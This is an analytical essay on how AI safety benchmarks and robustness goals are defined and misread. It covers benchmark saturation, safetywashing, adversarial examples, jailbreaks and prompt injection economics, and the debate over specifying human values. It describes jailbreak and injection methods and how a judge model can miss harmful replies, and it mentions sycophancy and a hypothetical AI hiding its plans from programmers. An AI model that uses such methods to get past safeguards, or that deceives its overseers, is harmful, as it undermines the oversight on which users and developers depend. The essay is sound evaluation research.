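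With those reservations, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of these were very high. The count includes stagnated benchmarks because the formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, even if it is well below the maximum. On Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems out of 500, and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose developers regularly replace the questions, the top models scored only about 79%, yet the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues describe that case as stagnation.

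### Older benchmarks and larger ones

Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation among older benchmarks, but they acknowledge that the trend is not statistically significant at the usual thresholds, so the difference could easily be chance. Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The paper's abstract still says that saturation rates increase with age, which many people expect because developers tune their models to benchmarks and the questions leak into training data.

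Their second reason for emphasising age is a regression that considered many properties of the benchmarks together, in which age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. That is some support, but 60 benchmarks are few for separating so many influences. The effect of test size is also partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower *S*. If the test in the example had 160,000 questions instead of 10,000, the same scores of 95% and 93% would give an *S* of 0.24 instead of 0.70.

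They also found no clear difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those that keep their questions private, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a sizeable benefit.

### When a full score does mean success

Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that if a benchmark is valid, its saturation means people can regard the task as solved. For example, a model that gets every answer right on a test of all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers can add three-digit numbers, and no harder test is needed to show this.

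Few safety benchmarks come close to covering every relevant case, because nobody can list every harmful request or every situation in which a model might deceive someone. Concluding from a full score that a problem is solved therefore requires a further argument that the questions represent the untested cases, including rare failures that a small test would miss. This also applies to the alignment tests that the newest models almost never fail. Without that argument, a saturated benchmark is still useful as a minimum requirement, since a model that starts failing it has a problem.

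*EvalSafetyGap*, which draws on 373 studies, is similarly cautious about the 29 saturated benchmarks. When scores are close, small differences between models are poor evidence that their abilities differ, though close scores don't prove that a benchmark is invalid.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks, which they defined broadly enough to include bias, privacy and fairness. They searched conference papers and preprints, then recorded the benchmarks' features in batches. After 160 benchmarks they were finding no new practices, but they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to discover what kinds of weakness exist, but it is less suited to estimating how common each one is. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

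The survey found that 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, test only predefined risks, using material such as a fixed list of jailbreaks or a set of sentences about demographic groups. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar risk, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past the model's safeguards. Five test for problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but often neglected in safety work, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Only two look for dangers nobody had anticipated, one of them by letting several models interact and checking for harmful group behaviour.

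Testing for known dangers makes sense, and most safety checks in other industries do the same, so the 81% is not a failure rate. But a pass on such a test covers only the dangers on its list. Yu and colleagues also found that 186 benchmarks (89%) use fixed data and 143 (68%) test a single exchange with the model.

In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. A rude joke and usable instructions for making a poison would each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks grade the severity of harm, and 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. In the others, the grades are based on the developers' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated justification. Even on a five-point scale, the step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 4 to 5, so averaging the grades may be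 meaningless.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A pass rate also ignores how often each kind of request comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests:

$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

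Two of the four rows in the table in their main text don't multiply out. For violence and extremism, it lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, which gives about 0.0015, but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.848 and 0.0593 give about 0.0090, but the printed result is 0.0012. A fuller table in the appendix has the refusal rates and results of these two categories the other way round, and there the arithmetic works. The main table evidently swapped them. With the appendix's figures, the results are:

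| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 11,500 |

The mistake makes violence and extremism look like the most frequent problem, when it is sexual content. It doesn't affect Yu and colleagues' general point. The model is about nine times as likely to let through a sexual request as one about self-harm, but the estimated number of sexual requests it lets through is about a thousand times as high, because people make them much more often.

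These figures are rough because they assume that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts and that WildChat's users are typical. Yu and colleagues warn about sampling bias in such data. The calculation also doesn't measure severity, and eleven bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than failing to refuse 11,500 requests for erotic fiction.

In a separate example, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform with about 1,000 daily users. On copyright, 0.6% of jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo, which many people would consider a good result. They multiply this rate by the share of requests that are jailbreaks (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round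 to $10,000. The award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the few enormous awards than an ordinary average would, so the true expected loss could be much higher. On the other hand, they count every jailbreak as a copyright request because they had no better figure. The estimate is useful mainly because anyone making it has to write these assumptions down, which reporting a pass rate of 99.4% doesn't require.

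Yu and colleagues' newest example concerns teenagers who ask chatbots for help with mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm is about 14 times as high, largely because they assume it reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. That estimate would be useful to a health authority deciding where to look first, but it is little help in judging which model is safer to talk to. It also depends on grading by a language model, whose grades exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of 30 sampled responses.

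### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve without any safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track the general capability of language models. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named for the practice of passing off capability gains as safety progress.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum, their capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for the strongest model they list.

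Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. They reversed some scores so that higher always means safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low.

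| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not jumping to stereotyped conclusions | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
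| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with model capability. A developer can raise these scores by training a larger model, so a higher score is weak evidence that any particular safety method works. Sycophancy, however, was worse in more capable models. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

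A benchmark's topic was a poor guide to how closely its scores tracked ordinary accuracy. Two measures that are both supposed to test the robustness of image classifiers gave very different results. Scores on ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the classifier's gradient, had a correlation of −41.8%. ImageNet-A had become another test of how good the classifier was, while the attack, which is recomputed for each classifier, still measured something different.

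Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is an even cleaner example because only the metric changes. On the same language models and the same questions, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% when Ren and colleagues used the Brier score and 20.1% when they used the root mean square calibration error. The reason is that the Brier score adds together two different things. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p(c)* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is

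$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[p(c)(1-p(c))\big]$$

A lower Brier score is better. The first term measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, while the second shrinks as the model becomes very accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time, and whose confidence is always 60%, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time, but whose confidence is always 85%, gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, even though its confidence is off by ten points. The Brier score is therefore fine for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but misleading for comparing the calibration of models with different ability.

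### Objections to the correlation test

An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates highly with capability. If stronger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, whether or not safety research caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that a property like this will probably improve as models get stronger, and suggest that safety researchers work on something else. Their results therefore bear more on effort-sensitivity than on whether a problem is solved. When a safety score rises with capability, the rise is poor evidence that safety research is effective.

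A low correlation with capabilities doesn't guarantee quality either, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation can also mislead. WMDP is a knowledge test with an inverted score, so a model too weak to know any biology looks very safe. It is therefore useful for comparing a model before and after unlearning, but not for ranking different models by safety.

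The 40% cut-off is rough because, with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%. The models also varied widely in ability, which tends to raise correlations. The same benchmarks might correlate less with capability among only the strongest models, which differ much less. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement as training methods change.

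Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from large risks down to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for research. The correlations show that two benchmarks based on people's preferences mostly measure capability, which doesn't establish that conclusion. An alignment theorist could accept this result and reply that these benchmarks never captured the failures that worry alignment theorists. Ren and colleagues themselves say that if such failures persist in stronger models, current benchmarks miss them.

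### From a benchmark's name to what it measures

In psychology, the jangle fallacy is the assumption that two things differ because they have different names. Ren and colleagues think some safety benchmarks encourage it. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions used to study scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA's correlation with capability was 77.7%, so it is mostly another capability test. But its developers presented it as material for experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from a more knowledgeable system. It can serve that purpose well even though a model's own score on it doesn't measure oversight. A benchmark's construct validity depends on how people use its score as well as on its questions.

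Yu and colleagues describe how safety benchmarks lose validity in two steps. Developers first turn a broad aim into a set of scenarios, then reduce the model's answers to a number. BBQ, for example, tests for bias by describing a slim patient and an obese one and asking which has had healthy habits. A real medical question would contain far more detail, and a model that passes the simple test might still treat the patients differently there. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) explicitly tie their definitions or measurements to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without such a link, it is hard to say what a score would mean outside the test.

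A larger review of benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025) covered 445 articles. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, it found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This weakness is separate from poor validity. If an article compares two models without estimating the noise, readers can't tell whether the better score reflects any real difference between them.

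None of these surveys counted how often people declared a problem solved because of a benchmark score. To do that, researchers would have to start from the claims in papers, developers' reports and commentary, and trace each one back to its test. The closest case, from Ren and colleagues, involves the bias benchmark BBQ. Some of its questions have answers stated in the text, and BBQ's developers meant these only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the questions with stated answers have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric. This misused the benchmark, but reporting a better score is a much weaker claim than saying that bias is solved.

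## How the robustness problem was restated for language models

A research problem, like a benchmark, can keep its name while its meaning changes. Researchers who protect models against hostile inputs have at different times wanted spam filters that withstand spammers, image classifiers that withstand tiny pixel changes, and chatbots that never help with anything dangerous. They put these aims in writing, so readers can see how they changed.

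### From hostile inputs to small pixel changes

In the 2000s, researchers were studying attacks on spam filters and other learned systems. These attackers have a lot of freedom, since a spammer can write any message that still advertises the product. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small to see could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. They weren't writing about security, but many later papers treated the effect as a security problem, mostly without building on the older work.

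Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty of these papers used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it only within a fixed limit, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of the papers had also narrowed the term "adversarial example" to mean only a slightly altered input, while Gilmer and colleagues use it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

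They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic case of each kind:

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A changed input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| A changed input with the same content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, which must stay watchable |
| Anything that looks normal to an onlooker | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
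| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

Attackers may prefer changes that nobody notices, but if those fail, they can usually try visible ones. The most popular example in the papers was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and works every time. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, and a defence that makes the classifier misread ordinary signs more often could leave passengers worse off.

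The usual limits on pixel values are a poor measure of how visible a change is. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it counts as a large change because so many pixel values differ.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested how far success under the narrow rules carries over to looser ones. They took Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit, and allowed large changes to the background while keeping every digit readable. Its robust accuracy was 0%. They call this unsurprising because the defence was not designed for such changes.

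### Why researchers chose the narrow problem

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped set up the narrow problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, he and his earlier co-authors meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

Robustness in image classifiers was easy to evaluate partly because small changes to an image don't change its correct label, so a program can mark any number of altered images without human help. Carlini adds in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that there is basically one way to find harmful changes, which is to follow the gradient, so a tester knows how to begin with any new defence. Retests of image defences showed that evaluation could still go badly wrong, but at least everyone agreed on what the tester was looking for.

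The narrow problem also has a logical connection to the broad one. Let *S(x)* be the set of small changes to an image *x*, and let *T(x)* be a larger set that includes them all. Write *R* with a subscript for robust accuracy against an attacker who may use that set. Since the attacker with more options can always do whatever the other one does,

$$S(x)\subseteq T(x)\ \text{for every } x\;\Rightarrow\; R_T(f)\le R_S(f)$$

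A classifier with 75% robust accuracy against small changes has at most 75% against the stronger attacker, and may have 0%. Resistance to small changes is therefore necessary but not sufficient for resisting the stronger attacker, as Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr later put it. But a system that uses the classifier may not need it. A car that drives safely when a sign is missing can tolerate some misread signs, so its developers might solve the practical problem without solving the narrow one.

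The narrow problem attracted researchers because it gave them a single number to improve. Carlini speaks of "hundreds and thousands of papers". Many of them described small changes as a danger to deployed systems, then measured only resistance to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues quote one that calls such changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". The best methods trained models directly for the score, and Gilmer and colleagues report that the benefits did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. A reader who combined the papers' stated motivation with a better score would still conclude that real applications had become more secure.

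Goodfellow disagreed with part of this critique, and the paper includes his view. He regards work on small changes as basic research that may help security later, and he thinks developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how they expect people to use the model. If a share *p* of inputs comes from attackers, the model's overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,C+p\,R$$

where *C* is its accuracy on ordinary inputs and *R* its accuracy under attack. For one defence, the paper calculates that it beats an undefended model only if attackers who follow the narrow rules are present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defence improved accuracy under attack but was never the best of the three options, whatever the value of *p*. A higher robustness score is therefore not enough to show that anyone should use the defence, even when the attacker follows the rules exactly.

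### From pixels to harmful text

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that with the move to language models, researchers now study problems that are less clearly defined than the old ones, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They list seven difficulties and mark which ones affect each of six research areas. They mark 33 of the 42 combinations, and they mark defining success as a difficulty in all six areas.

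| Research area | What defenders want to prevent | Main new difficulties | Marked, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Harmful replies | Harm has no agreed definition, and attackers may type anything | 6 |
| Models that resist retraining | Someone with a copy of the model teaching it dangerous skills | The attacker can change the model as well as the input | 5 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Tampering with training data | Training has several stages, and a clean model for comparison can cost millions of dollars | 7 |
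| Prompt injection | An AI agent obeying instructions that an outsider planted in something it reads | Tests need a realistic working environment, and planted text can take any form | 6 |
| Membership inference | Someone working out which records were in the training data | Near-copies blur who was "in" the data, and retraining for comparison is impractical | 3 |
| Unlearning | A model keeping knowledge it should have lost | The aim grew from single records to whole subjects | 6 |

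These areas changed in different ways. Researchers studying membership inference still try to determine whether a record was in the training data, but with large models they have lost the clean comparisons they used to do this. Jailbreaks raised a new question. Resistance to retraining would have made no sense as a goal for image classifiers, because an attacker who could retrain a classifier could simply teach it to give wrong answers.

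The marks are also rather coarse. Rando and colleagues mark prompt injection as a problem where success is difficult to define, yet they write that the attacker's goal is often clear and that testers can measure success directly, for instance by checking whether the agent sent an email it should not have.

Defences became harder to build for language models because the best methods for images depended on a limit on how much an attacker could change the input. Adversarial training searches within that limit for harmful changes, and a certificate proves that the limit allows none. Without a limit, developers can train only against attacks they already know, or add filters and hope these cover the rest.

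Attacks also became harder to search for automatically, because a program can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel value. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. That may be changing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker, trained by trial and error, that found strategies the company's human testers had missed. The post doesn't directly compare the AI attacker with human testers, but it weakens the case that automatic search is hopeless for text.

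### What counts as harmful, and who decides

A classifier should give an altered image the same label as the original, and any other label is an error. There is no such reference answer for judging a chatbot's reply. The harm from a page of chemistry depends on whether it is correct, what the reader already knows and what they plan to do with it. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear whether a model has failed if it merely repeats a dangerous passage that the user supplied.

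The missing definition also explains why there is no limit on what the user can type. Image researchers had to restrict changes to the picture, because replacing all of it also changes the right answer. A harmful reply is supposed to be unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no natural reason to restrict the user's words.

Keyword searches and judge models replace "harmful" with something a program can check. Early judges often counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, even useless replies. Judges can also make a defence look better than it is, because an attack that works on the chatbot may also cause the judge to miss the harmful reply.

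A subtler problem arises when the defence resembles the judge. Suppose attackers get a chatbot to produce 1,000 harmful replies, and the judge recognises 900 of them. Defence A filters replies with the same model that serves as the judge. Defence B uses an unrelated filter that is better at the task:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies blocked | 900 | 950 |
| Harmful replies that reach the user | 100 | 50 |
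| Of these, recognised by the judge | 0 | 45 |
| Measured attack success | 0% | 4.5% |
| Actual attack success | 10% | 5% |

Defence A gets a perfect score because it has already removed everything the judge would flag. The 100 replies it lets through are the ones the judge misses. (The figure of 45 assumes that the judge recognises 90% of what defence B misses.) This can happen even if the filter and the judge are not identical, since models trained on similar data tend to miss similar things. Experts could expose the problem by checking a sample of the replies that both the filter and the judge passed, but this is slow and expensive.

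### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their argument, one of which is that researchers are finally working on the right problem, and it looks harder because the real world is harder. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for, but the two papers still agree that researchers should say whether they are securing real systems or studying how models fail. Rando and colleagues accept vague targets for securing real systems when the danger is clear, but want precise ones for studying how models fail.

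Rando and colleagues answer those who think jailbreaks are the simpler problem by arguing that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to define what it means for a chatbot to "never" reveal it, and hard to test.

Some people would accept less than a guarantee. Developers increasingly protect chatbots from misuse by combining several safeguards and keeping some of the details secret. Rando and colleagues grant that this approach protects users, but it also makes the system hard for outsiders to test properly. Developers also often update their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat an earlier test.

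The most common objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that poor evaluations make progress hard to track. That concession is substantial, because fewer people come to harm if casual attackers fail more often, even if a determined expert still succeeds.

The paper's current title leaves no room for that concession. The version accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, is called *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The earlier title was about the problem's difficulty, which does not rule out progress. The abstract changed much less. In 2025 it warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress", and Rando and colleagues now write that it "may be failing" to do so. The rest of the abstract's argument still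 rests on the same three reasons, with no new measurement. Evidence from the intervening months may have influenced the change, such as the successful attacks on most of twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Carlini also worked on. Someone who cites only the title would report a firmer conclusion than the abstract gives.

### From stopping prompt injection to making it expensive

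AI agents read web pages and emails written by strangers, so their developers have to decide what to aim for. Many security professionals expect a complete fix because they remember SQL injection, an older problem in which data sent to a website could act as a command to its database. Programmers learned to keep commands and data strictly separate, and the problem is now rare on websites.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no built-in way to separate them. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, distrust products that claim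 to "stop" them, and avoid language models where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

Two weeks later, OpenAI took a similar position, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it wants to keep making exploitation harder. Its more ambitious goal is for people to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. OpenAI's head of security described much the same goal in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and aims for agents that can do valuable work without "significant" risk from it.

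These statements set a different success criterion from the one that SQL injection met, and they leave its threshold open. OpenAI does not say how expensive an attack would have to be, so any improvement would count as raising the cost. It would be unfair to call the statements a retreat, because none of them withdraws an earlier promise of elimination.

When it introduced its browser agent, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. If every attempt succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would need about nine tries on average instead of about four. Whether that is enough depends on what a try costs and what a success is worth. Suppose an attacker spends *D* on developing an attack and *c* on each target, reaches *N* targets, succeeds with probability *p* and gains *v* from each success. The attack pays when

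$$N\,p\,v > D+N\,c$$

With made-up values of $10,000 for *D*, one cent for *c*, $100 for *v* and 10% for *p*, the attacker breaks even at about 1,000 targets. Halving *p* raises this to about 2,000, which hardly matters to someone who can send a million emails. Reducing *v* can do more. If a success is worth only five cents, the attacker loses money on every target. David C recommends measures that reduce *v*, such as giving an agent that is reading a stranger's email no more access than the stranger would have. The calculation applies only to attackers who want to make money, since someone who wants to cause damage may accept a loss.

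By March 2026 OpenAI had broadened its account of the problem. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception, so spotting malicious text is only part of the task. The Decoder, a technology news site, had objected to OpenAI's earlier comparison of prompt injection with online scams. It argued that people can learn to recognise scams but only the developer can repair the agent, so the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to be fooled because humans are. The objection is fair about responsibility, but it doesn't show that a complete repair is possible. The Decoder itself concluded that sensitive tasks such as banking are hard to justify until the flaw is fixed, which is close to David C's advice.

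### Comparing verdicts across a restatement

Madry and colleagues claimed resistance for their digit classifier only within a limit, so its failure on altered backgrounds does not make it a false success. A claim that the same result protected deployed systems would have been false from the start.

An image classifier that fails on small pixel changes also fails any broader aim that includes those changes. But chatbots have different inputs, errors and attackers, so the failure doesn't carry over to them. Slow progress on images is a reason to distrust weak evaluations of language models, but it can't show that jailbreaks are impossible to prevent. Gains on CIFAR-10 also don't count as partial progress towards a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests.

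For prompt injection, a fall in the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% is an improvement if the aim is to make attacks harder, but a failure if the aim is to eliminate the problem. Listing robustness as "unsolved since 2013" groups small pixel changes, harmful text and planted instructions together, so readers can't tell whether a decade of work failed on one problem or made some progress on several.

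## The dispute over whether the value alignment problem was redefined

Robustness researchers changed their aims openly, but in the debate over aligning AI systems with human values, people disagree about whether anyone changed the aim. By 2023 GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Some people concluded that alignment was easier than its best-known pessimists had claimed. The pessimists replied that they had never considered getting AI to do these things hard.

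Most of the argument concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Much of what the three wrote before GPT-4 is still online, so readers can check which problems they called hard.

### What people called hard before GPT-4

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome happen, and uses it to wish her far from the centre of the building. An explosion that throws her out would satisfy this wish. A better wish would have to mention her life and health, and then everything else the person values.

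Yudkowsky concluded that no short description captures what people value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he added that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, an AI that had every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever.

In an early version of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares applied the same worry to software. He expected a superintelligent machine to act as programmed, but warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". In a 2017 talk he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about.

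Researchers outside MIRI described similar failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed harmful side effects as one of five research problems. One example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A robot rewarded only for a clean floor gets no reward for protecting the vase, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone.

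Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov took up this problem in a 2019 blog post, *Learning Preferences by Looking at the World*. They proposed that a robot could infer some unstated wishes from the room itself, since an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been careful not to break it. They said they were not discussing robustness or unfamiliar situations. Even a perfectly robust robot would break the vase if its reward ignored vases.

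### What Barnett argued

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguished three things that people often conflate. An AI system understands human values if its beliefs about them are accurate. It specifies them if people can ask it how good an outcome is and get roughly the answer an ordinary person would give. It cares about them if it tries to bring about what people value. Understanding doesn't guarantee a specification, because a system that knows what people want might lie about it or stay silent.

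Barnett claimed that MIRI's researchers had described specification as hard, or at least not trivial, and had used the complexity of human values as a reason to expect alignment to be hard. He argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, at least in text, and he expected later models to do better. He concluded that this part of the old problem had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, and that its researchers should say so.

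Barnett warned at the top of the post that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand human values. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values or that specification was completely solved. Several people still replied to a claim he had said he was not making. A year later, he partly blamed his own careless wording.

### The reply that caring was always the hard part

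Yudkowsky answered that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting the right content into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it means there is so much content to get in. He compared GPT-4's good predictions of human judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which improve a part that was never the main obstacle.

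Defenders of this view also explain why a system's beliefs might improve without its preferences improving. False beliefs about people make a system's predictions worse, so training tends to correct them. But a system with the wrong preferences can predict just as well, so the same training does not push it to change them.

Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about values when programmers could already make the system consult a person. Barnett thought it much more useful to have the function in a computer. Another commenter's reason was that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could take part in every step of a system's reasoning.

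Soares came closer to answering Barnett's actual claim. He argued that answering moral dilemmas is not the hard part of specifying values. The hard part is finding something that stays good when a powerful system pursues it. Suppose programmers replace the true value of an outcome, *V*, with a rating function, *U*. The system then picks

$$x^*=\arg\max_x U(x)$$

Even if *U* agrees with *V* on almost every outcome, *V(x\*)* can be terrible, because searching for the highest rating favours outcomes that *U* overrates. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is disastrous but *U* rates it above every good plan. An assistant that considers ten random plans has about a 1% chance of encountering a disastrous one. A more powerful system that searches a million plans will find about 1,000 disastrous ones and choose one of them, so *U* is useless for that system even though it is fairly safe for the assistant.

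Barnett accepted much of this in the comments. He agreed that optimising a human-level specification to the extreme might lead to strange failures, and that making superintelligence safe would take further work. He thought large numbers of well-aligned, roughly human-level systems could help with that work.

He also argued that GPT-4 makes human values easier to point to, because a program can now refer to them briefly by telling a system to ask GPT-4. A commenter objected that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, including bad ones. The objection assumes that training favours simple goals. A standard way to write this is

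$$P(g)\propto 2^{-K(g\mid W)}$$

where *K(g|W)* is the number of bits needed to describe goal *g* to a system that already has world model *W*. Suppose a weak system needs 60 bits for human values and 50 bits for a bad goal that does equally well in training. A stronger system needs 25 and 15. Human values have become much easier to describe, but the bad goal is still about 1,000 times as likely (2¹⁰). GPT-4 is good news on this account only if it shortens the description of human values by more than it shortens the alternatives, and nobody in the exchange measured that.

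Some of Barnett's supporters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 doesn't care, since it behaves helpfully and nobody can reliably read a model's motives. If no behaviour short of a catastrophe could count for or against caring, the claim can't be tested in time to be useful. One commenter who shared MIRI's concerns did name a test in advance, saying they would change their mind if developers could make language models resistant to jailbreaks without adding filters.

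### Checking the claims against the dates

The reply about caring predates GPT-4. Soares wrote in the abstract of the later version of *The Value Learning Problem*, which Barnett dates to 2016, that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's researchers gave the example of people who understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described an AI built to produce smiles that realises its programmers would dislike its plans and hides them. Such an AI would have to understand what its programmers want.

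But the same people also treated specification as a problem. In the 2016 paper Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk he said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the result correctly to the part of the system that chooses actions. Barnett also found a page about the "central problem of value identification" on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to create. It describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the page, such a function "probably solves the whole problem", and as of 2017 no formal proposal for reaching it had survived criticism.

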